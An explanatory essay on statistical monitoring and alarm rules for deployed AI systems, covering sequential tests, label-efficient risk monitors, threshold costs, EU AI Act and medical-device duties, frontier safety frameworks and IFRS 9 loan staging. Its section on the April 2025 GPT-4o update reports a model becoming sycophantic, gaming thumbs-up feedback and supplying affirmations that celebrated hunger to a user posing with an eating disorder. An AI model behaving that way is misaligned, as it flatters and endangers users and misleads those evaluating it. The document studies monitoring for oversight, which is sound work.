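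Tests designed for continuous checking are called **anytime-valid**. They work like a bet against the claim that the system is healthy. The bettor starts with €1. Each checked answer multiplies the money by 0.03 ÷ 0.02 = 1.5 if it is wrong and by 0.97 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.99 if it is right. If the true error rate is 2%, the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97 ÷ 0.98) = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at €100 then has at most a 1% chance of ever going off while the error rate stays at 2%, no matter how often anyone looks.

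The money triples on a day with 15 errors, so if the error rate rises to 3% on the first day of betting, the alarm goes off in four or five days. But a normal day with ten errors cuts the money to 38% of what it was. After 100 healthy days, almost nothing is left, and the same rise would take about three months to detect. The logarithm of the money changes by 0.416 × (errors − 12.3) each day, which is a CUSUM with an allowance of 12.3 and no floor. Adding the CUSUM's usual floor at zero solves the problem, but it replaces the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen with a known average time between false alarms. That is usually the better choice for a service that runs for years.

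### Tracking a model's risk

The bet works because each answer is simply right or wrong and the agency takes the 2% as known. Podkopaev and Ramdas need neither assumption. Their method tracks a model's risk, which is its average loss on any scale with a fixed minimum and maximum. It works as follows:

1. From labelled cases collected before deployment, compute an upper bound U on the model's original risk.
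2. Choose a tolerance, the increase that is too small to matter.
3. As correct answers for live cases arrive, update a lower bound L on the current risk, using a formula that is valid at every moment.
4. Raise the alarm when L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This holds even if the correct answers arrive late or in batches. U includes an allowance for an uncertain baseline, which the daily limit of 20 lacked, but this allowance can make the alarm less sensitive. In one of their simulations with 1,000 baseline cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. The margin would be smaller for an assistant that is rarely wrong, but a 2.5-point margin would prevent an alarm if the risk rose from 2% to 4%.

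Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on distorted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. It raised no alarm for most of the distortions, and consistently raised one only when the digits had been moved sideways, which looks harmless to a person but greatly increased the network's errors. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. A drift detector would probably react to all of these changes.

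When conditions keep changing, L applies to the *running risk*, the average since monitoring began, which can change slowly. Suppose the benefits assistant works normally for 100 days and then its error rate doubles to 4%. With a tolerance of one point, the running average passes 3% only after another 100 days, and the alarm comes later still. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) covers a related scheme whose expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger. The daily limit follows the same pattern, taking 1.9 days to detect a two-point rise and 8.2 days to detect a one-point rise.

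### Fewer labels

For most deployers, the correct answers are the expensive part. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from another model. For the benefits assistant, their basic estimate would be:

error rate = share of unreviewed answers the grading model flags + (share staff find wrong − share the grader flags), both among the reviewed answers

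If staff find 3.6% of the reviewed answers wrong and the grader flags 5.8% of them, the grader overstates the error rate in that sample by 2.2 percentage points. If it also flags 6.5% of the unreviewed answers, the estimated error rate is 6.5 + (3.6 − 5.8) = 4.3%. The term in parentheses corrects the grader's bias and is recalculated for each estimate. If the savings limit changes and the grader keeps using the old one, the staff's reviews will reveal the resulting mistakes. A bad grader makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee holds regardless of the grader's quality.

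They tested this on a small language model answering questions from standard benchmarks, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step, and mixed in harder questions from step 200. The running risk crossed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method that used only the labelled answers raised its alarm at about step 530. Using the unlabelled answers as well therefore brought a modest gain, cutting a delay of about 250 steps by about 30, or by about 80 with the best grader. The tests also allowed a false-alarm probability of 25% in most cases, which few deployers would accept, and a stricter setting would lengthen all the delays.

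*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness: tests for any change in the data raise alarms over harmless changes. The method ranks each new case against a set of earlier cases by how unusual its correct answer is according to the model. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the method bets against this as in the €1 example. Before ranking, it gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs. If a factory closes and more people ask about unemployment benefit, earlier unemployment questions get more weight, and there is no alarm unless the answers themselves are unusual. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. It determines when the reweighting starts and helps to find the cause of an alarm, since an alarm without any change in the inputs points to a change in the correct answers.

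The main monitor still needs the correct answer for every case. Prinster and colleagues compared its delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on three public data sets, in 200 runs each. The table gives the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm. In the first pair of columns, both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the second pair, both allowed an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases.

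| Data | WATCH, 1% ever | Risk test, 1% ever | WATCH, one per 20,000 | Risk test, one per 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast under the stricter guarantee. The looser guarantee suits a long-running service better, but WATCH's advantage under it nearly disappears on two of the three data sets.

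Podkopaev and Ramdas had earlier found the opposite for unweighted tests of this family. In their simulations, the tests missed a harmful change that was present from the start, caught only some of those that came after 100 normal cases, and reacted similarly to slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift. Much of the disagreement probably arises because WATCH begins with a large set of cases from before the change, while the earlier simulations gave the tests little or nothing to compare with. An agency that switches on such a monitor after a bad update would have the same problem.

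The guarantee in *WATCH* relies on the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The paper's first four versions left this condition out, and Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. They say it holds automatically for the change their software tests for, so their experimental results are still valid.

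### No labels at all

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) needs no labels from the deployer. It computes 12 signals from the output of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. These signals include the classifier's confidence in its first choice and the gap between its first and second choices. A simple formula, trained on labelled data from the developer, turns the signals into a probability that the classification is right. The method then averages these probabilities over the deployer's unlabelled data and compares the result with the average on the developer's test data.

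An ordinary monitor treats the system as healthy unless there is evidence otherwise, so when there is too little data it raises no alarm and its owner is reassured. The filter instead starts from the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a permitted margin. It returns "suitable" only if the data rule that out, and "inconclusive" otherwise, including when the sample is too small.

In the main test, models sorted satellite images by land use. Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 comparisons with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 comparisons where accuracy on the new images was at least three points lower. It sometimes wrongly returned "suitable" when the drop was smaller, and it often failed to approve a sound model when accuracy had risen by less than three points. The evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because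 they all use different combinations of the same 46 groups of images, with three trained models.

The filter is reliable only if the estimated probabilities are right, on average, for both the old and the new data, and nobody can verify that without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the developer collect a small labelled sample from time to time and adjust the margin by the error it reveals, although they did not use this adjustment in their experiments. They designed the filter only for changes in inputs. After the savings limit changed, a classifier trained on the old limit would be as confident as before, so the filter would approve it. They also assume that developers and users supply representative data and don't try to get around the filter.

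Zhang and colleagues' combined method looks like the better choice for the benefits assistant. It needs some staff time every day, but it can detect a change in the correct answers. In one of their image tests, a method without labels had not raised an alarm when the experiment ended, long after the risk had crossed the limit.

### What counts as normal variation

A threshold is often a percentile. For example, the alarm may go off when today's reading is higher than 95% of the readings a healthy system would give. Setting this threshold requires estimating the distribution of healthy readings, and an error in that estimate can change whether the alarm goes off, even if the baseline and the system stay the same.

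*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) shows this in a simulation of 17 AI agents at a bank. The monitor converts each agent's written reasoning into a list of 128 numbers. It averages 500 approved examples to get a baseline, averages the latest 100 examples from live use, and measures the angle-based distance between the two averages. This distance is above zero even for an unchanged agent, because both averages come from limited samples.

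One common way to find the normal range is to split the 500 approved examples into two halves many times and record the distance between them. For the bank's most important agents, this set the limit much too low because the halves were not the same sizes as the samples the monitor compares. Healthy agents exceeded the limit about 90% of the time, when the target was 5%. The noise grows with 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. This is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves but 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the monitor's samples. When Narayanan and Nagaraj redrew samples of 500 and 100 instead, three healthy agents that had been at more than 1.2 times the old limit were at 0.70, 0.74 and 0.83 times the new one.

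The same mistake can also make a monitor too lenient. Less important agents had only 50 approved examples, so each half contained 25, and the comparison between halves varied more than the real comparison did. The limit for one such agent was 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052. The simulation had deliberately altered that agent, but under the wrong limit the monitor issued only a mild warning.

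The simulation used random vectors from a single run and a large artificial drift, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on real agents. The arithmetic about sample sizes doesn't depend on how realistic the simulation is. An auditor who checks a percentile threshold should therefore ask how the developer generated the healthy readings and whether the sample sizes match those in use.

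### Costs and tired staff

None of these calculations says whether one false alarm a year is too many. Naveed and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an organisational decision that depends on what the system is for and needs managers and subject experts as well as engineers. A rough cost formula can at least make the decision explicit:

yearly cost = false alarms per year × cost of one + deteriorations per year × days to catch one × harm per day

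Suppose the benefits assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and twice a year its error rate rises from 2% to 3%, adding 100 wrong answers a day. If a wrong answer costs €20 on average, each rise causes €2,000 of harm a day. Suppose also that a false alarm costs €10,000, including staff time and the needless return to an older version.

| Alarm at | False alarms | Late detection | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
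| 18 errors | €48,900 | €16,100 | €65,000 |
| 19 | €24,200 | €22,600 | €46,800 |
| 20 | €11,400 | €33,000 | €44,400 |
| 21 | €5,100 | €50,100 | €55,300 |

A limit of 20 is the cheapest of these, though 19 is close. The CUSUM from the earlier example would cost about €28,000. If a wrong answer costs €100, because some claimants lose a month's housing support, the cheapest daily limit falls to 18. The result also depends on whose costs the formula includes. A developer that pays for every false alarm but for none of the wrong answers would save money each time it raised the limit, and would save the most by having no alarm.

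The formula assumes that somebody responds to every alarm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people have to sort real alerts from false ones, and they expect balancing sensitivity against workload to get harder as AI systems and their monitors grow. With a single series, a limit of 20 and two real deteriorations a year, about two alarms in three are real. With 40 series and the same two deteriorations, about 46 alarms a year are false and only one in 24 is real. Staff who have seen 20 false alarms in a row will reasonably start to ignore alarms, which delays detection. If they act on only half the alarms, the average time to catch a rise to 3% doubles from eight days to 16.

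Narayanan and Nagaraj address this problem with two limits. A reading between the lower limit and 1.5 times that limit sends a sample of the agent's work to a human reviewer while the agent keeps running. A higher reading, or a warning that stays unresolved for too long, takes the agent out of service. The lower limit can then be sensitive, because a false alarm there leads only to a review. The benefits agency could similarly check a second sample at 20 errors and withdraw the update only if that sample is also bad.

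## What an alarm obliges anyone to do

When the benefits agency's trigger fires, the service manager has to withdraw the latest update. That is only one of the steps an alarm can lead to:

| Step | In the benefits assistant | Who can take it | Cost if the alarm was false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inform | Tell the developer and the agency's management | Agency | A few emails |
| Investigate | Check 2,000 answers instead of 500 and look for the cause | Agency, with the developer's logs | Some days of staff time |
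| Restrict | Send all housing questions to staff | Agency | Longer waits for some claimants |
| Roll back | Return to the previous version | Usually the developer | Loss of whatever the update improved |
| Withdraw | Switch the assistant off | Agency | Every claimant waits for staff |

The best step depends on the cause. A rollback undoes a faulty update but doesn't help when the law changes, as with the new savings limit. If housing questions make up 30% of the traffic and cause all the extra errors, sending them to staff removes those errors and keeps the service running for the other 70%.

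### Automatic consequences and duties to decide

A rule can set the consequence in advance, as the agency's does. It can also oblige somebody to decide what to do, preferably by a deadline and with written reasons.

An automatic consequence is fast, and nobody can prevent it by arguing once the alarm goes off. But it also follows a false alarm, and it is the same whatever the cause. A duty to decide allows time to find the cause, but it delays the response and gives the choice to a person who may have reasons to keep the update.

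The figures from the cost formula give a rough idea of how much delay is acceptable. With a limit of 20 errors, about two alarms in three are real. A needless rollback costs €10,000, and each day at an error rate of 3% does €2,000 of harm. Over three alarms, investigating before rolling back saves one needless rollback but adds 2 × €2,000 = €4,000 of harm for each day the investigation takes. Investigating first is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than two and a half days, assuming it always correctly determines whether the alarm is real.

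A default combines the two approaches. The older version returns after 24 hours unless the service manager signs a statement explaining why it should not, so claimants get the older version if the manager is away or undecided. Narayanan and Nagaraj's bank monitor has a similar default for unresolved warnings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, although its testers had doubts about it. The company had no rule for how to act on such doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

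The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them (reward signals) and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but according to the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

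OpenAI then ran its usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | No failure mentioned |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
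| Expert testing | Staff who know the intended behaviour talk to the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. The testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The safety evaluations could block a release, but the company had used its tests of hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mainly to track progress.

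OpenAI had to choose between good figures and the subjective doubts of a few experts. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After two days of watching usage and feedback, the company concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

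The behaviour went beyond flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. In its notice *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users and admitted relying too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been rewarded for earning in training. A model that had learned to please users would do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved. Of the checks, only the expert testing could have caught the problem, because the testers compared the model with a description of how it should behave.

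It is harder to judge whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, their unease is poor evidence against any one of them. OpenAI had shipped only five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, too few to estimate how often such doubts turn out to be right. But the company describes a choice between releasing the update and withholding it, when it had less drastic options, such as delaying the release for a week while someone wrote a test for whatever was bothering the testers.

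OpenAI afterwards changed its release rules so that it has to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measures or qualitative signals even when A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

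These rules require someone to make a decision. They don't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, and OpenAI did not name the person who gives the approval. Whoever decides will now consider a tester's doubts but can still overrule them.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt three days after the rollout began, while Anthropic took thirty days to start fixing its routing fault. The GPT-4o problem was much easier to diagnose because it affected everyone and was visible in single answers.

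### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Article 72 requires a developer to set up a monitoring system, proportionate to the risks, that collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life. The data must be good enough for the developer to judge whether the system still complies with the Act, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*. The article does not specify any measure, threshold or time window.

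The developer makes those choices in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Authorities can ask for that documentation, but the developer does not have to publish it. The original Act required the European Commission to prescribe a template for the plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dropped that requirement so that developers could fit their plans to their own organisations. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The change saves developers work but will make their plans harder for authorities to compare.

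Other articles contain the duties to act. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must inform the developer and the authority and suspend its use. Both duties begin when somebody concludes that the system breaks the Act or presents a risk, and a rise in errors from 2% to 4% does not settle whether it does. Article 15 comes closest to providing a baseline, because it obliges the developer to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

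Article 73 sets the deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days described earlier for reporting serious incidents. They run from when the developer or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page lets a developer that doesn't yet have all the facts send an incomplete report first. The developer must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

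The same article requires the developer to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. A developer that wants to patch a fault overnight should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for authorities. For some risks, the warning would come late. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, compared the Act and California's SB 53 with their own criteria for escalating an incident and found three weaknesses in the design of such rules:

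- Some rules require confirmed harm. A developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) may never see what the thieves do with them.
- Rules about single incidents miss harm that only becomes visible in a pattern of many small events.
- Some thresholds are legal questions that nobody can answer in a hurry, such as whether an event infringes EU law protecting fundamental rights.

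One proposal is for regulators to define measurable proxies for the legal questions in advance. It also calls for rules for grouping related events and judging their combined severity. Under these rules, 200 extra wrong answers a day about housing support could count as one incident. The proposal depends on data that may not exist in one place. Gomez and Machado found that intelligence services and journalists had discovered some influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems.

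Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect reports of near misses, events that almost caused harm, but no widely used system does this for AI.

### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their developers must do. They will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not move Articles 72 and 73, which keep the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, therefore lists both articles as applicable since that day for AI in many regulated products.

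In practice, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems probably bind almost nobody yet, because the definition of a high-risk system is in the postponed part. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when that part begins to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An agency that in 2026 bought an AI system for deciding benefit claims, and never had it redesigned, could run it for four years before the Act required a monitoring plan.

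Not all the authorities meant to receive the reports are in place either. Developers report to a national authority, or to the Commission's AI Office if the system runs on a general-purpose model from the same company (with some exceptions). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only a limited number of member states, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had notified the Commission of their contact points. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025 but was still a draft.

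### Medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI report most incidents under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the AI Act. Article 88 of the medical regulation is closer to a monitoring trigger than anything in the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could upset the balance of benefit and risk and make the device unacceptably dangerous. The authority may then make its own assessment and require measures.

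The manufacturer sets the expected frequency, statistical method and observation period in its own documents. Suppose a program that reads X-rays produces an average of ten minor incidents a quarter, and the incidents occur independently. If the manufacturer declares ten as the expected number and uses a 5% significance level, it has to consider a report at 16 incidents. At a 1% level, the threshold is 19. If it declares 15 and keeps the 5% level, the threshold is 23, more than twice the true rate. All of these choices look like ordinary statistics on paper, so whoever checks the plan has to ask where the expected number came from.

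The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different arrangement for AI that changes after approval. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a **predetermined change control plan** with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. The protocol contains acceptance criteria, for example that a retrained program must find at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set. If an update meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application, but it can't use the plan to release an update that fails.

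This threshold applies only to updates before release, so it does nothing about a device that gets worse because hospitals have bought new scanners. (Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions are reported to the FDA under separate rules.) As with OpenAI's old release process, an update can also meet every criterion in the plan and still be bad in a way that nobody thought to include.

| Rule | What sets it off | Who picks the threshold | Who sees it | What has to follow |
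| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The developer's own monitoring | Developer | Authorities, on request | Left to other articles |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | Legislature | Everyone | Report, investigation, corrective action |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | A significant increase in lesser incidents | Manufacturer | Authorities and the body that certifies the device | Report |
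| US change control plan | An update that fails its tests | Manufacturer, with the FDA's approval | FDA; the public gets a summary at most | No release under the plan |

### What companies promise

The largest AI developers also set rules for themselves in safety frameworks. These deal mostly with capability thresholds, but those too are only useful if crossing one leads to action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the ideal as a pair of thresholds, a key risk indicator and a key control indicator. For example, if a model completes a simulated attack on a computer network in more than half of its attempts, the company's filters must stop at least 99% of requests for such attacks. If the company can't meet the 99% requirement, it pauses development or release until it can.

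SaferAI, which made that assessment, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in December 2025. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Any of the companies could have scored higher by copying the others, since adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would have earned 54%.

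The criteria come from a risk management model that SaferAI's own researchers helped develop, and the scores cover what companies have written down. A company with a vague framework may still act responsibly, but outsiders have little besides these documents to help them predict what a company will do after an alarm.

The law may even encourage vague commitments. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though SaferAI's researchers consider it unclear what would count as a violation. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate its framework by not pausing, unlike one that has promised to pause at a stated figure.

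*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of three leading companies. It also cites an earlier count by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which found that nine of 12 published policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. The conditions differ between companies. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Companies also tend to use their own unpublished tests, which makes it difficult for anyone else to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

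Anterola and colleagues propose to convert the different wordings into a common unit, the harm that AI adds in a year:

added harm = (attacks × chance of success × harm per success) with AI − (the same product) without AI

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, 1% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The harm is $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the harm rises to $60 million, so the model has added $40 million. An auditor could check each estimate, and a regulator could set a minimum standard for every company. But the estimates are hard to get. The paper's cyber model uses illustrative guesses, though public studies support its figure for total cybercrime losses. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any figure.

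The proposal for the automation of AI research looks much more like a monitoring trigger. It measures AI progress, establishes a baseline trend and checks whether a new model breaks that trend. It is easier to operate because it needs no estimate of harm, but it doesn't show how dangerous a faster pace would be.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's assessment, and two months later it weakened one of its central commitments. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under version 3.0 the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 also dropped cyberattacks as a category. Version 2.2 had listed them as a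 possible serious risk without setting a threshold. Anterola and colleagues observe that Anthropic still tests for them but has no policy commitment tying the results to safeguards.

Anthropic, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, argues that safety is "a collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on several developers. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. Google DeepMind similarly writes in its framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers take comparable ones.

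The objection is that the condition removes the pause when competition is strongest. If two evenly matched companies have both adopted it, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to stop, however bad its test results are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already warned that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could lower their standards together. Anterola and colleagues add that one company's weaker conditions put pressure on the others to match them. They see common minimum thresholds as the remedy. These would also address Anthropic's concern about stopping alone.

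The old pledge had a value that the new one lacks if one company's pause would prompt other companies or their governments to act. Otherwise, it mainly put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and the company might have abandoned it under pressure anyway. Neither side has direct evidence, because no leading developer had tested such a pledge by the time Anthropic withdrew it.

### Reclassifying a system when its risk rises

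An alarm can also change the rules that apply to a system from then on. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a framework that the US think tank published in March 2026 for agencies such as police forces and courts, works this way. Systems with substantial risk need a new assessment every year. Five kinds of event require a full assessment immediately:

- an update that changes the system's core functions, learning process or decision logic
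- use for a new purpose or a new group of people
- unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance
- signs of bias or a constitutional problem
- a change in the relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions

If the assessment puts the system in a higher risk class, the agency must start to meet all the requirements of that class at once. If it puts the system in the prohibited class, the agency must stop using it immediately. Suppose a police force uses a program to sort incoming reports, then starts using it to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol. The new purpose requires a new assessment, but a trigger based only on error rates would not go off if the program's error rate stayed the same.

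Appendix H defines the consequences of an alarm much more precisely than the conditions that trigger it. It doesn't specify how far performance must decline, so an agency and its vendor can disagree about whether a rise in errors from 2% to 3% is enough. It also assigns the reassessment to the vendor, which would bear part of the cost of a higher classification. The protocol isn't law, and it advises agencies to negotiate monitoring duties into their contracts. An agency could use its contract to set the missing threshold and to name someone other than the vendor to do the reassessment.

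Appendix H describes only moves to a higher class, so a vendor that fixes the fault has no set route back to the lighter requirements. By contrast, a bank loan that recovers can return to the first stage under the accounting standard IFRS 9.

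## How finance sorts loans and models by deterioration

IFRS 9 is an accounting standard that governs, among other things, how banks outside the United States account for loans that may go bad. It took effect in 2018. Under the previous standard, IAS 39, a bank recorded a credit loss only after something had gone wrong with the loan. Under IFRS 9, it makes a provision as soon as it lends. A provision is money set aside against expected losses, and it reduces the bank's profit. Its size depends on the loan's stage:

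| Stage | Loans | Provision covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | New loans, and older ones whose risk has not risen significantly | Losses from defaults in the next 12 months |
| 2 | Loans whose risk has risen significantly since the bank made them | Losses from defaults over the rest of the loan's life |
| 3 | Loans in default, or with similar evidence that the borrower won't pay in full | Losses over the rest of the loan's life |

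### When a loan changes stage

A loan moves from stage 1 to stage 2 after a *significant increase in credit risk*. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which wrote IFRS 9, did not specify how large the increase has to be. At each reporting date, banks must compare the risk that the borrower will default over the loan's expected life with the same risk on the day they made the loan, according to *Significant increases in credit risk* (2015), an IFRS Foundation staff paper that quotes the relevant paragraphs. Each loan therefore has its own baseline, and a rise of two percentage points matters more for a loan that started at 1% than for one that started at 20%.

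The IASB considered and rejected a single absolute risk limit for all loans. A lender that specialises in risky borrowers charges them more interest to cover the expected losses, yet an absolute limit could put its loans in stage 2 from the first day. An absolute limit would also miss deterioration among safe borrowers. If a bank grades borrowers from 1 (safest) to 10 and moves loans to stage 2 only above grade 5, a loan stays in stage 1 when its borrower slides from 1 to 5. The benefits agency's 4% limit is also absolute. A rule modelled on IFRS 9 would set the limit relative to the launch rate, say at double. That gives 4% for this assistant, which launched at 2%, but 12% for one that launched at 6%.

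Three further rules modify the comparison:

- **Thirty days past due.** Banks must presume that the risk has risen significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late. They can rebut this with evidence, for example that a payroll company's breakdown made thousands of solvent customers pay late. Since risk usually rises before a borrower misses a payment, a bank with earlier information, such as a forecast of unemployment, has to use it.
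- **Low risk.** A bank may assume that there has been no significant increase if the risk is still low at the reporting date. An investment-grade credit rating is the standard's example of low risk. A default probability that goes from 0.1% to 0.4% has quadrupled, but the bank may leave the loan in stage 1.
- **Return to stage 1.** A loan can go back once its risk is no longer significantly higher than at the start. Banks first keep it in stage 2 for a probation period, according to Forrest (2024), in *Unavoidable Model Risk in Expected Credit Loss models under IFRS9 and CECL*. Without one, a loan near the threshold could change stage at every reporting date.

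### One loan in two stages

Suppose a borrower owes €100,000 and the bank expects to lose 40% of that if the borrower defaults. The probability of default within 12 months is 3%. The probability over the loan's life was 5% when the bank made the loan and is now 15%. Leaving aside the discounting of future losses, the provision is:

provision = amount owed × share lost on default × probability of default

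- Stage 1: €100,000 × 0.40 × 0.03 = €1,200
- Stage 2: €100,000 × 0.40 × 0.15 = €6,000

The borrower's finances are the same in both lines. Moving the loan to stage 2 reduces the bank's profit this year by €4,800, or by €4.8 million across 1,000 such loans. If the bank waits a year, it reports the higher profit now, and it avoids the larger provision if the borrower recovers in the meantime. The rule therefore gives banks an incentive to delay, whether or not a particular bank acts on it.

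The jump occurs because loans are sorted into stages. American banks follow another standard, CECL, under which every loan has a lifetime provision from the start. The provision for the same loan would begin at €2,000 and grow by €400 for each percentage point increase in lifetime risk, reaching €6,000 without a jump. A bank could still save money by underestimating the risk, but not by delaying a change of stage.

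The IASB had proposed a method without jumps in 2009. In *Methodological thoughts on expected loss estimation for IFRS 9 impairment*, Reitgruber (2014) explains that the IASB dropped it because banks would have had to align their risk and accounting systems completely. He quotes the board's view, in the final standard, that the 2009 proposal represented expected losses most faithfully. The stages are a compromise that made the rule easier to operate but also created the incentive to delay.

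### How to define a significant increase

Most banks divide a loan's current default probability by the original one and compare the ratio with a threshold. Botha, Oberholzer and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and comparing SICR-events for classifying impaired loans under IFRS 9*, object that this takes two accurate estimates for every loan and a threshold that nobody has justified. They propose to predict directly whether a borrower will be behind on payments some months later. Their definition of "behind" has three parameters:

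- how many payments the borrower has missed (one or two)
- for how many months in a row (one to three)
- how far ahead the model has to predict (three to 36 months)

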